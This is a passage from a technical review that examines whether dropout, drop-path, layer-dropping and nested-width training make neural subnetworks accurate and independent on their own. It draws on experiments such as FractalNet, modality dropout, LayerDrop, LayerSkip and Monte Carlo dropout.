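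The layout gives some support to the idea that the other columns helped the deepest one. Columns share a softmax layer but no convolutional weights, so a global step on the deepest column is almost the same as a training step for a plain 40-layer network. The plain network trained badly, so global steps alone would probably not have been enough to train the column well. This suggests that the help came from the steps in which columns were joined.

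The deepest column may have learned by imitating its neighbour, but the joins also give the error signal shorter routes back to early layers, which could have made the column trainable without imitation. Larsson and colleagues mention both effects and call their explanation a hypothesis, but they did not run an experiment to separate the two. If the deep column did learn by imitation, that counts against specialisation, because it learned to reproduce its neighbour's work.

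### Paths with different inputs

In a multimodal network, each path receives a different kind of data (a modality), such as text, sound or images. Modality dropout blanks out a whole input at random during training. These networks are a harder test than FractalNet because a path may lack information that the task needs. Researchers also routinely test multimodal networks with an input missing, including networks that weren't trained for it, and these provide the control that the FractalNet experiments lack.

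*Negative Co-learning to Positive Co-learning with Aggressive Modality Drop* (Magal, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses "negative co-learning" to describe a network that trains on several modalities but, when given only one, does worse than a network trained on that one alone. In its example, networks classified emotions in recorded conversations. Given only words, a network trained on words, sound and video labelled everything as neutral and scored 27%, while a network trained only on words scored 45%. Blanking the sound and video 80% of the time during training raised the first network's score to 47%. These scores are averages over five runs in a small study. The three-input network merged its inputs at the start, so it had no separate paths to compare.

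*MSNN-LINet* (Clinger, 2026) does use separate paths. The network classifies indoor scenes from a colour photograph and a depth map, which records how far away each point is. Each input has its own stream of layers, and a third stream combines their signals at every layer and makes the final prediction. Testing an input stream "alone" means blanking the other input while the combining stream stays on, so the result reflects both the tested stream and the combining stream.

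Without modality dropout, the network reached about 95% accuracy on its training images, but only about 20% with either input missing. Clinger then blanked one input at a time, with a probability that rose from about 2% to 48% over the first 30 epochs. With this change, each stream alone reached 55 to 65% on the training images. The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged over categories, for the main dataset and a smaller one.

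| Dataset and training | Colour alone | Depth alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN RGB-D, no dropping | 15.0% | 14.4% | 43.5% |
| SUN RGB-D, gradual dropping | 33.7% | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| SUN RGB-D, separate networks | 36.0% | 37.4% | – |
| NYU Depth V2, no dropping | 27.0% | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| NYU Depth V2, gradual dropping | 37.8% | 40.3% | 50.8% |
| NYU Depth V2, separate networks | 40.4% | 40.2% | – |

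Dropping more than doubled each stream's standalone accuracy on SUN RGB-D, although both streams remained slightly less accurate than networks trained on only one input. The gain with both inputs is much less certain, because Clinger tuned the networks with and without dropping separately, so they also differ in settings such as weight decay and training length, and reports no margins of error. Clinger also claims that every dropping schedule improved accuracy with both inputs, but the paper's table shows 43.2% for a constant rate, below the 43.5% for no dropping.

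In Clinger's interpretation, each stream learns only its half of a joint pattern when trained without dropping, and dropping makes the streams more redundant. The streams still differ because one takes colour as input and the other takes distance, but dropping pushes both towards doing the whole classification.

Ordinary training also doesn't always make the streams dependent on each other. Clinger also trained the network on 100,000 frames from ScanNet, a larger collection of indoor scans, with and without modality dropout, keeping everything else the same. Without modality dropout, the colour stream alone still scored 94.6% on ScanNet, but the depth stream alone scored only 27.4%. With it, they scored 98.9% and 97.3%. Modality dropout therefore mainly improved the depth stream, since the colour stream was already useful alone. This comparison is better controlled than the one on SUN RGB-D,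 and it suggests that ordinary training made the depth stream depend on the colour stream.

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, found the same variation on a larger scale. They trained networks on text and images and then removed the images, testing 27 combinations of architecture and dataset with three runs each. In every combination, the average score was lower than that of a network trained on text only, by between 0.03 and 15.5 points. The largest gap occurred in a network with cross-attention, which lets each modality's representation draw directly on the other's.

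Sui and colleagues also tried adding a second loss to that network, computed on the text with the image blanked. This similarly trains the text path to work alone, but without random dropping. The text-only score rose by 13.57 points, to within about two points of the text-only network's, while the score with both inputs fell by 0.94, the same trade-off as in the linear example.

### A stronger check with four sensors

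Mena, Ienco and colleagues (2026) test Clinger's result more strongly in *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification*. They classified crops at 29,642 locations from optical images, radar, weather records and terrain, and repeated the training and testing on ten splits of the data. One of the methods they compared, FCoM, drops sensors at random during training and leaves out missing ones when it combines features. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which account for both false alarms and misses.

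| Training | Optical alone | Radar alone | Weather alone | Terrain alone | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor dropping | 57.8 | 37.1 | 30.9 | 10.0 | 73.3 |
| FCoM | 73.3 | 54.2 | 46.1 | 21.5 | 75.1 |
| Separate networks | 72.5 | 55.6 | 46.5 | 21.8 | – |

The pattern matches Clinger's. Dropping brings each sensor's standalone score close to that of a network trained on that sensor only, and here the score with all four sensors also rises a little. The sensors are still not equally useful. Terrain data contains far less information about crops than an optical image does, so FCoM's terrain score stays low. Three other sensor-dropping methods scored lower than FCoM, with single-sensor averages from 39.9 to 47.9, against 49.1 for the separate networks.

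Some of the improvement in the table may come from how the networks handle missing sensors rather than from dropping. The network without dropping received zeros in place of the missing sensors and combined features computed from those zeros with features from the available sensors. FCoM leaves missing sensors out. A fairer comparison would treat missing inputs the same way in both networks.

Mena and colleagues' methods are another reason for caution. They average the predictions of whichever sensors are present, and an extra loss pulls the sensors' features for the same location towards each other. In one ablation, they removed every part of the training that dealt with missing sensors or single-sensor predictions. One sensor alone still averaged 53.4, compared with 49.1 for the separate networks. Sensor dropping is therefore not necessary for standalone accuracy, which training can also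 produce by making the sensors' features more alike.

Dropping worked much less well on a task of recognising everyday activities from 19 body-worn and other sensors. The four dropping-based methods averaged between 32.3 and 49.6 on one sensor alone, against 59.1 for separate networks. A likely reason is that random masks almost never leave just one of the 19 sensors on. If each sensor drops out half the time, a quarter of masks leave exactly one on when there are four sensors, but only about one in 27,600 does when there are 19.

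Of the two methods that Mena and colleagues propose, Co-Miss trains on combinations of missing sensors, while FullCo trains each sensor's own prediction directly. Given only one of four sensors, they scored almost the same, 54.7 for Co-Miss and 55.8 for FullCo. Given only one of 19, Co-Miss scored 43.3 and FullCo 56.4.

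## Can layers or widths be removed from a network trained to lose them?

Some networks lose almost no accuracy when a layer is removed, even though they were trained with every layer present. This is surprising because, unlike one of FractalNet's columns, the removed layer has no parallel path to take its place. Any test of layer-dropping has to start with these networks, because they may already have the tolerance that layer-dropping is meant to produce.

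### Residual networks with no practice

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without dropping layers during training. One was a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks. The other was a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which each layer receives input only from the one before it. They then deleted one block or layer at a time and measured the error without retraining.

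Deleting any VGG layer reduced the network to guessing, whereas deleting a residual block made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the image, where the effect was modest. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results, although deleting the blocks that shrink the image had a larger effect.

The error rose smoothly as the researchers deleted more randomly chosen blocks. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks raised it from 6.1% to around 20%, though the paper describes this as a slight drop in performance, and deleting 20 severely reduced accuracy. When the researchers swapped random pairs of blocks in another test, the error again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder, even though shuffling creates sequences of blocks that never occurred in training.

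So a residual network can tolerate losing some blocks without being trained for it. Most of the network was still running in the tests that went well, so they aren't evidence that a block or a small group of blocks would be accurate on its own.

Veit and colleagues also repeated the single-block test on a network trained with stochastic depth. It was only slightly more resilient than the plain one, mainly at the shrinking blocks. They conclude that plain residual networks already don't depend on individual layers. But this test could hardly have shown a large benefit, since the plain network lost so little accuracy without one block. Deleting 10 or 20 blocks from both networks would have been more informative, though the paper doesn't report this. Stochastic depth prepares a network for such deletions, since each training step nearly always leaves out between 8 and 20 of the 54 blocks.

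### Why losing a block does so little harm

Veit and colleagues explain their results by counting routes. A signal can go through each block or around it, so a residual network of n blocks has 2ⁿ routes from input to output, whereas VGG has one. Deleting one block removes half the routes. Deleting 10 of 54 leaves 2⁴⁴ routes, about a thousandth of the original. (The paper says roughly a millionth, but 2¹⁰ is 1,024.) On this reading, the network resembles an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, so losing some routes lowers accuracy gradually.

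The length of the routes matters too. Most routes pass through about half the blocks, but nearly all of the error signal that reached the first layer in training came along routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of the total. Short routes are also the most likely to remain after a deletion. After 10 blocks are deleted, about 10% of the 10-block routes remain, compared with 0.04% of the 27-block routes. After 20 are deleted, only 0.5% of the 10-block routes remain, which is consistent with the severe drop in accuracy at that point.

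To check that short routes are enough, the researchers trained the network again with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which left out more than half the blocks. The full network's error was then 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% after the first training. They did not report the accuracy of a network of 23 blocks.

Veit and colleagues acknowledge that the routes are not members of an ensemble in the usual sense. Each member of an ensemble makes its own prediction. The third block of a residual network applies a non-linear function f to the sum of everything that came before it, and f(a + b) generally differs from f(a) + f(b), so the block's output doesn't divide into one contribution per route. The paper shows that accuracy declines as an ensemble's would, but it doesn't measure how accurate any single route is.

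Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, propose a different explanation. They divide a residual network into stages, each a run of blocks that work at the same image size. The first block in a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the later blocks refine it. Deleting a later block gives the next one a slightly worse estimate of the same features, so it can still work much as before.

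They make this precise by requiring each estimate to be right on average. If a feature's final value is A and its estimate after block k is a_k, the average of a_k − A over all images should be zero. The average change made by each later block must then also be zero. They checked this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero, and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth, the estimates were too low.

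This is modest support, because nobody can observe A directly. The target has to come from the network itself, and a running total usually gets closer to its own final value as more terms are added. Greff and colleagues also cite visualisations of one filter whose response became sharper over three successive blocks without changing into something else. In the first block, the nine image patches that activated it most showed three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights.

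Larsson and colleagues have a simpler objection to the ensemble interpretation. If each block makes only a small change, deleting one is like adding a little noise to the input of the rest of the network. Performance might then decline gradually because the network tolerates noise, rather than because its many paths are independent. Their other argument relies on the standalone accuracy of FractalNet's deepest column, which is weak evidence about how residual networks behave.

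All three explanations predict a gradual loss of accuracy, so the smooth curves can't decide between them. They differ on which deletions should hurt most:

- If the number of open routes is what matters, any two blocks should be about equally important, because deleting either closes half the routes.
- On the refinement account, the blocks that begin a new stage should matter most, and blocks should be interchangeable within a stage but not between stages.
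- If the damage is like noise, it should depend on how much a block changes the signal, and random noise of the same size should do similar harm.

The extra damage at the shrinking blocks favours refinement over simple route-counting, because those blocks begin new stages. The shuffling test is less useful because it only swapped blocks of compatible dimensions, so it could not move a block to a different stage, where refinement predicts failure. The last explanation is also compatible with refinement, and Larsson and colleagues present the two together. The obvious test of that explanation would be to replace a block's contribution with noise of equal size, but none of the three papers does this.

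If Greff and colleagues are right, single blocks are poor candidates for modules. Neighbouring blocks do similar work on the same features, and this redundancy is why the network can lose one of them. They cite an experiment in which all the blocks in a stage shared one set of weights, sometimes with little loss of performance. A whole stage has a more distinct function, but the next stage depends on it completely.

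### Training with layers missing

The best-known layer-dropping methods date from 2016, 2019 and 2024 and were tested on networks that are now small or old. Those tests are still the most direct evidence, because they compare networks trained with and without dropping.

Stochastic depth, the earliest of these methods, improved the accuracy of the full network on small images. Huang and colleagues used it to reduce the error of a 110-layer residual network from 6.41% to 5.25% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.76% to 24.98% on CIFAR-100. (Their text gives the CIFAR-100 baseline as 27.22%.) The error of a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.67% to 4.91%. Stochastic depth did not improve accuracy on ImageNet, where the error after 120 epochs was 21.98% with it and 21.78% without it.

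They do not report the accuracy of any shortened network, so these results don't directly show how accurate one would be on its own. Their two explanations for the gains, stronger error signals in early layers and averaging over many shorter networks, could both hold even if none of the shorter networks were accurate alone.

LayerDrop, by contrast, was designed to produce shorter networks. Fan and colleagues dropped every layer with the same probability, 0.2, during training, then removed every other layer. Their main example was a 16-layer language model trained on 100 million words from Wikipedia. They measured its perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely next words, so lower is better. The full model had a perplexity of 18.3 on the test text, against 18.7 for a model trained without LayerDrop. Cut to eight layers, it had a perplexity of 20.78, but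 this was on the validation text, a separate sample, so the figure is only roughly comparable with 18.3. Retraining the shortened model improved its perplexity only to 20.56, so it had nearly all of its ability before retraining.

Fan and colleagues also report that, in language modelling, translation and summarising, ordinary models performed poorly once layers were removed, while shortened LayerDrop models did better than small models trained from scratch. This comparison, which the FractalNet and stochastic depth papers lack, is strong evidence that layer-dropping makes shortened networks more accurate on their own.

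The advantage was less consistent for RoBERTa, a model that researchers pre-train on general text and then adapt to specific tasks. A six-layer model cut from a LayerDrop network scored higher than a six-layer model trained from scratch on three of four tasks. At three layers, the cut model scored higher on two tasks and 4.3 points lower on another. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the cut models on each task before testing them, so the scores don't measure how accurate the models were without further training.

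#### Subnetworks that training never ran

The eight-layer language model also helps distinguish whether a subnetwork works because its layers are generally independent or because that exact subnetwork was trained. Unlike FractalNet's columns, the subnetwork Fan and colleagues extracted almost never ran during training. With 16 layers and a drop probability of 0.2, the chance of drawing the mask that removes exactly every other layer is 0.8⁸ × 0.2⁸, about one in 2.3 million. If training draws one mask per step, a million steps would probably never include it.

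So a subnetwork can work without having been trained as a unit, but not every subnetwork does. Fan and colleagues found that removing consecutive layers was harmful, particularly when they removed the first or last half of the model. Training was equally likely to drop any particular set of eight layers, so how often it ran each subnetwork can't explain the difference.

The network probably tolerates the scattered mask because the mask consists of gaps that were common in training. At each training step, any layer inside the stack has a 12.8% chance of being missing while both its neighbours are present. The chance that eight particular consecutive layers are all missing is about one in 390,000. The network seems to have learned to handle short gaps, and this ability carried over to many short gaps at once.

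The researchers also removed random sets of eight layers and found that the layers nearest the input and output were the most important. The layers had not become interchangeable, even though LayerDrop gave each one the same chance of being dropped during training.

#### Training each exit directly

LayerSkip removes the end of the network, the kind of cut that LayerDrop handled badly. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, wanted language models that could stop early and predict the next word from an intermediate layer. They combined two changes to training. The first is layer-dropping at a rate that rises with depth. In a model of L layers, counted from 0, layer l has the drop probability

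p_max · (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

The probability of skipping a layer is zero for the first layer and p_max for the last. For Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, p_max was 0.1, so on average only about 1.4 layers were skipped at a time. The second change is an early-exit loss, which trains the model on the errors it makes when the output of intermediate layers goes straight to its final prediction step. Each training step used four of the 32 layers as exits, in rotation.

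The table compares the original model with one that received LayerSkip training, each run with all 32 layers and with only the first 16. HellaSwag and MMLU are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores about 25%, while TriviaQA requires a written answer.

| Measure | Original, all 32 | LayerSkip, all 32 | Original, first 16 | LayerSkip, first 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 4.32 | 4.30 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
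| HellaSwag | 57.0% | 56.6% | 31.5% | 43.8% |
| MMLU | 46.0% | 43.1% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| TriviaQA | 58.5% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 11.8% |

The first 16 layers of the original model are nearly useless for producing text. LayerSkip makes them much better, but they are still a poor substitute for the whole model, especially when the task is to write an answer rather than choose one. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest that errors compound over an answer of several words, and that choosing among a few options is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary.

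Some of the improvement may come from extra training, because the LayerSkip model was trained on 52 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) than the original. The paper also gives no result for a separate 16-layer model of the same width, so we can't tell how close these 16 layers come to matching one.

Layer-dropping itself can't have trained the first half of the model to work alone, because at these rates the chance of the last 16 layers all being dropped at once is less than one in a quadrillion. The early-exit loss directly trains the model to predict without those layers. In a smaller experiment that supports this explanation, Elhoushi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for increasing lengths of time. Predictions from its middle layer became drastically worse even as those from its final layer improved. Layer-dropping reduced this deterioration, but the early-exit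 loss prevented it. This resembles the contrast between local and global drop-path.

LayerSkip also had a drawback in newer models. With Llama 3 8B, it reduced perplexity at the middle layer from 110,000 to 12.2, but the full model's MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 60.5%.

### Removing layers from more recent language models

Elhoushi and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had used layer-dropping to train the usual kind of large language model, which predicts text one token at a time. Yet such models often have layers they don't need. According to *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), Men and colleagues (2025) could remove middle layers with minimal loss of performance, and Gromov and colleagues (2025) found that up to half the layers in some models were dispensable under suitable conditions. Pruning methods often retrain the shortened model, so these results may not measure how accurate the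 remaining layers are on their own.

The same paper repeats a common explanation based on layer normalisation, a step that rescales signals to a standard size. Most current language models normalise the input to each layer but not the running total to which the layer adds its output. This total grows with depth, so each later addition changes it proportionally less, until deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged. Larsson and colleagues make a similar argument about small changes that look like noise. A layer that barely changes its input is easy to remove even if no other layer does the same job.

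Deep layers aren't always the easiest to remove, although the explanation implies they should be. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single layers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, two 80-layer models from 2024. Removing the first layer raised perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, the damage increased with depth, so the shallower ones were more redundant. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) found that redundant layers are concentrated in one region in some architectures and spread throughout the network in others.

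Studies may disagree partly because they remove layers in different ways. A layer that is harmless to remove alone may be essential once its neighbour has gone, so ranking layers by the effect of removing each one alone doesn't predict the effect of removing several in a row. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) avoided this problem in a family of vision models by testing every run of consecutive layers. Long runs could be removed from the early part of the network, but only short ones near the output, which is the reverse of what many studies report for language models.

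These results show that much larger models, like the plain residual networks, can tolerate a missing layer without having been trained with layers missing, so this tolerance is not evidence of such training. The results also suggest that some layers matter much more than others, since the first few are often indispensable and the location of the spare ones varies between architectures.

### Training a few chosen widths

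Engineers can also shrink a network by making its layers narrower. The usual methods put the units in a fixed order and keep the first k, rather than dropping units independently, so every larger network contains all the smaller ones. Nested dropout chooses k at random, while slimmable networks train at a few set widths. MatFormer applies the same idea to the Transformer, and Google used it in Gemma 3n (2025), a model for phones and laptops that contains a smaller working model.

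This nesting reverses one of dropout's main effects. Return to the example with two inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1, and suppose that training uses the first input alone half the time and both inputs the other half, without rescaling. The average loss is

½(1 − w₁)² + ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

It is zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Ordinary dropout favoured an even split, but nesting favours having the first unit do as much of the work as possible. If one unit isn't enough, the second learns to correct the remaining error. Drop-path was meant to prevent this anchor-and-correction arrangement. The inner network works without the outer units, but they never have to work without it.

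Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale in *Nemotron Elastic*. They started from Nemotron Nano V2, a trained NVIDIA model with 12 billion weights, and trained it further so that it also contained models with 9 and 6 billion. They first ranked its parts by importance, judging units and attention heads by the size of their activity, and each layer by how much the full model's output changed when that layer alone was removed.

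Each training step then used one of the three sizes. A small additional network, the router, set how much of each kind of part to keep, and the less important parts were removed first. The selected model learned to imitate the output of the original 12-billion-parameter model, which is called distillation. After 110 billion tokens of training, engineers could cut out either smaller model and use it without retraining.

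Taghibakhshi and colleagues report that the extracted models match or exceed the accuracy of the best comparable models of their size, and that producing them took about a seventh as many training tokens as compressing the large model separately for each size. NVIDIA repeated the approach in *Star Elastic* (2026), which placed models of 23 and 12 billion weights inside one of 30 billion, using 160 billion tokens. The practical case for these methods is good, but they are weak evidence about random omission because the smaller models get their ability from a strong parent model, distillation and direct training at their exact size. Comparisons with other developers' models also reflect differences in data and training.

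A network that works at three sizes after training at those three sizes doesn't show that its parts are generally independent. A better test would use sizes or combinations that training left out. MatFormer used different widths for different layers, in combinations that had never been run in training, and reported that the resulting models were accurate. Each layer had been trained at its chosen width, though, so only the combination was new, as with LayerDrop's scattered gaps. A much harder test would be to keep only the outer units, which the smaller models leave out. Nested training gives no reason to expect these to work without the inner units, which were present at every training step.

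## Are the subnetworks that dropout samples independent models?

Drop-path and layer-dropping choose among a fairly small number of columns or layers, whereas standard dropout can draw 2⁸⁰⁰ different masks for a single layer of 800 units. Hinton and colleagues suggested that a dropout network works like an average over all the corresponding subnetworks. On this ensemble interpretation, each subnetwork is a model in its own right, and averaging them lowers the error because different models make different mistakes. But two subnetworks drawn at p = 0.5 share about half their units, so they may well make the same mistakes.

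### How dropout differs from bagging

Bagging is the standard ensemble method that most resembles dropout. It draws several random samples from the training examples, with replacement, trains a separate model on each sample and averages the models' predictions. Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, list three differences:

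- Dropout's subnetworks share weights, so updating one changes nearly all the others.
- Training stops when the ensemble as a whole starts to overfit, whether or not any one subnetwork has finished learning. Most subnetworks never receive a single update.
- Dropout uses the rescaled full network instead of averaging the subnetworks one by one. This approximates their geometric mean, whereas bagging usually takes the ordinary (arithmetic) mean.

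A subnetwork that training never sampled can still be accurate, as LayerDrop's eight-layer language model is, because its weights were trained as parts of other subnetworks. This sharing of weights is also a reason to doubt that the subnetworks are separate models.

### Testing the average

Srivastava and colleagues had compared the rescaled network with averages over random samples of masks, and *Maxout Networks* (2013) had done the same for a different kind of unit. Warde-Farley and colleagues removed the sampling error by using networks small enough to run with every mask. Each network had two hidden layers of 10 ReLU units, giving 2²⁰ (about a million) masks. The seven yes-or-no tasks were telling apart four pairs of handwritten digits and two pairs of forest types, and deciding whether a point lies inside a diamond.

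Researchers trained 50 networks per task with different settings and compared each rescaled network with the exact geometric mean of its subnetworks. The error rates were very similar, and a statistical test found no significant difference on any task. Switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean never changed the error by more than 0.75 percentage points.

So the shortcut works, at least in small networks. This doesn't show that the subnetworks are independent, because the shortcut is also accurate when they all give nearly the same answer.

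In *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018) question whether the full network should be approximating the subnetworks' average. They took a language model trained with dropout and changed the drop rate only when evaluating it. On the training text, the loss fell steadily from 2.878 at the original rate, averaging over masks, to 2.731 with dropout off. They conclude that dropout primarily trains the full network, and that the full network isn't a low-compute substitute for the ensemble.

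Averaging did help on new text from a standard collection of newspaper articles. The full network had a perplexity of 58.6, and the best arithmetic average over masks had 55.3. But Melis and colleagues suspected that averaging merely made the predictions less extreme, which helps with rare words. When they softened the full network's probabilities directly, with one adjustment to its softmax layer, its perplexity fell to 56.0. About four-fifths of the gain was therefore possible without averaging over subnetworks. On handwritten digits, where such softening isn't needed, averaging over masks made the loss worse.

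### Separate training makes a worse ensemble

Dropout does not seem to work simply by averaging many thinned networks. Warde-Farley and colleagues trained such networks separately on MNIST, and their average did worse than dropout. The best of 50 dropout networks had an error of 1.06%. They used that network's settings to train 360 separate networks, each with one random mask that stayed fixed during training and testing, and each on its own resample of the training images. Averaging the predictions of all 360 gave an error of 1.66%.

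The researchers point out two weaknesses in this comparison. An ensemble of 360 networks is far smaller than the one dropout implicitly averages, and they chose the settings to suit dropout, not the separate networks. Resampling may also have hurt the separate networks, since a resample the same size as the training set contains only about 63% of the distinct training images.

Hara, Saitoh and Shouno (2017), in *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning*, got a similar result in a much smaller test, in which networks learned to imitate a fixed teacher network. A network of 100 hidden units trained with dropout at p = 0.5 had a lower error on new data than the average of two separately trained networks of 50 units each. It did about as well as a network trained with an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which involves no ensemble.

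Both experiments suggest that dropout's subnetworks benefit from sharing weights. This supports the original argument about co-adaptation, since a unit in a separately trained network can adapt to one fixed set of other units. But it also makes dropout's success poor evidence that its subnetworks are independent.

### Dropout boosting

Warde-Farley and colleagues also tested whether each subnetwork has to be trained to give the right answer by itself. Ordinary dropout updates a subnetwork based on its own error. Their alternative, dropout boosting, draws the same random masks and still updates only the sampled subnetwork, but bases the update on the error of the whole ensemble. They used the rescaled full network's output as the ensemble's prediction.

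In the earlier two-input example, ordinary dropout heavily penalises the weights (2, −1), but dropout boosting has nothing to correct because the subnetworks' average output is exactly right.

The researchers trained 50 networks with dropout boosting, using the same 50 groups of settings as the dropout networks, and another 50 with neither method. Dropout was consistently better than ordinary training. Dropout boosting was on average little better than ordinary training, although some individual networks did very well with it. The average difference was not significant (p > 0.7, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance).

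Warde-Farley and colleagues conclude that noise alone, even noise identical to dropout's, is not enough to produce the benefit. They present this as evidence against explaining dropout as learned robustness to noise, but that goes too far. Dropout boosting never penalises a network for being wrong under a particular mask, so it does little to make the network robust. The experiment does show that the masks have to affect the error that training reduces. It is the best evidence here that dropout's benefit depends on training subnetworks to be right by themselves.

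#### A reward for agreement

The two training objectives are closely related. Let p_m(y) be the probability that the subnetwork with mask m assigns to the correct answer y, and let p_ens(y) be the probability that the ensemble assigns to it. Then

average of log p_m(y) = log p_ens(y) + log Z

Z is the sum, over all possible answers, of the geometric mean of the subnetworks' probabilities for each answer. If all the subnetworks assign the same probabilities, Z is 1 and log Z is 0, and both are lower if the probabilities differ.

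Ordinary dropout raises the left-hand side, whereas dropout boosting raises only log p_ens(y). Dropout therefore also rewards the subnetworks for agreeing with each other. The earlier pair of subnetworks assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, giving an ensemble probability of 0.75. Their average log probability is −0.40, of which −0.29 comes from the ensemble's error and −0.11 from the disagreement.

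This is the counterpart, for classifiers, of the variance penalty in the linear model. It applies only to the training examples, so subnetworks may still disagree about new ones. But it is the opposite of what one would design to obtain a diverse ensemble. (Dropout boosting also resembles the limit that Chizat and colleagues describe for very wide networks, in which updates come from the full network and apply to a random subset of units. If the resemblance holds, most of dropout's benefit should disappear there.)

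### Accurate models can make the same mistakes

Suppose three networks each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and we take the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of questions. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right on only 80%. Testing the networks one at a time can't distinguish these two cases, because each network has the same accuracy on its own in both.

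Real ensembles fall somewhere in between. Suppose the three networks give a common answer on a random 70% of questions and answer independently on the rest. Each is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right only 82.9% of the time. Their inter-rater agreement is 0.7, on a scale where 0 means their errors are independent and 1 means they are always right and wrong together. The 1,001 voters in the first section did so well only because their errors were independent.

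### How different are dropout's samples?

Monte Carlo dropout makes the ensemble explicit by leaving dropout on after training, running each input through the network several times with different masks, and averaging the predictions. Researchers often use the spread of these predictions to judge how uncertain the network is. They usually compare the method with a deep ensemble, a group of full networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

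Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how often two networks choose different classes for the same image. They applied random masks at various rates to a trained network and compared each masked network's predictions with the original's. Less accurate networks disagree more because they make more errors, so they divided the disagreement by the error rate. At similar accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed with the original much more than masked versions of it did. The gap was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

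The paper mentions training with dropout only for the two smaller networks, at a rate of 10%. The results for larger networks may therefore come from applying dropout masks to networks that were trained without dropout.

Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021) separate accuracy from diversity more clearly in *Ex uno plures*. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with subnetworks that share no weights. To make these, they randomly divided the weights in each layer of a network into five groups and trained each group as a separate network. In another version, they chose the groups one at a time. For each group, they trained all the weights still available, used an algorithm that scores each weight's importance to select a fifth of the original number, and trained those further before starting on the next group.

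The table shows results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. The dropout ensemble averages 30 masks, and the others have five members each.

| Ensemble | Average member's accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy | Inter-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.3% | 73.3% | 0.776 |
| Separate subnetworks, random groups | 71.4% | 75.1% | 0.655 |
| Separate subnetworks, selected groups | 72.3% | 76.3% | 0.648 |
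| Deep ensemble | 72.7% | 76.7% | 0.652 |

The first two rows are the most informative because their members are almost equally accurate. Averaging 30 dropout samples gained 2.0 points, while averaging five separate subnetworks gained 3.7 points. The separate subnetworks were about as diverse as independently trained full networks, although each had a fifth of the weights.

The dropout samples were competent models. On average, they scored within two points of a single network of the same design, which the paper labels "deterministic" and which scored 73.0% in its main comparison. But Zhang and colleagues note that dropout rates are typically only 10 to 20%, so each sample contains most of the network. At a 10% rate, two samples share about 90% of their units and, between two layers that both have dropout, about 81% of their weights.

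Zhang and colleagues attribute the low diversity to this overlap, to joint training, or to both. Their comparison can't separate these causes because the subnetworks in the second row don't overlap and were also trained separately. Extra diversity didn't always raise accuracy. On CIFAR-10, inter-rater agreement fell from 0.708 for dropout to 0.597 for the random groups, but ensemble accuracy was almost the same, at 94.4% for dropout and 94.3% for the random groups.

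Even the separately trained networks in a deep ensemble are far from strictly independent. Their agreement was 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.65 on CIFAR-100, and Fort and colleagues also found that they disagree less than networks with unrelated errors would. Some images are hard for every network. Dropout's subnetworks are even less independent, but the difference is one of degree.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

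More recent papers mostly agree that dropout's samples lack diversity, although few measure it directly. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) lists low diversity as a disadvantage of Monte Carlo dropout, on the grounds that every sample comes from the same parent model. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) tested diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Averaging up to 20 dropout samples worked no better than a deep ensemble, and often worse. The paper attributes this to the masks weakening the network. Its deep ensembles also failed to bring the expected improvement, even after a change that made their members more diverse, so low diversity was not the only problem.

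BatchEnsemble, a method related to dropout, gives all its members the same main weights, and each member rescales the inputs and outputs of every layer in its own way. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) predicted that these members would be more diverse than dropout samples but less diverse than separate networks. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained four members on MNIST and found that they almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar images, whereas the members of a deep ensemble often did. This shows that an ensemble whose members share their main weights can behave almost like one model, though the experiment didn't test dropout itself.

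Training networks separately doesn't guarantee useful disagreement between them, and dropout samples can be informative about uncertainty without being independent models. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) tested whether predictions vary more where the error is larger, using new data that differed strongly, moderately or mildly from the training data. For five separately trained networks, the correlation between variation and error was 0.83 under the strong change, but only about 0.04 under the other two. The paper suggests that the five networks had converged to essentially the same solution. Monte Carlo dropout kept a moderate correlation under the moderate and mild changes.

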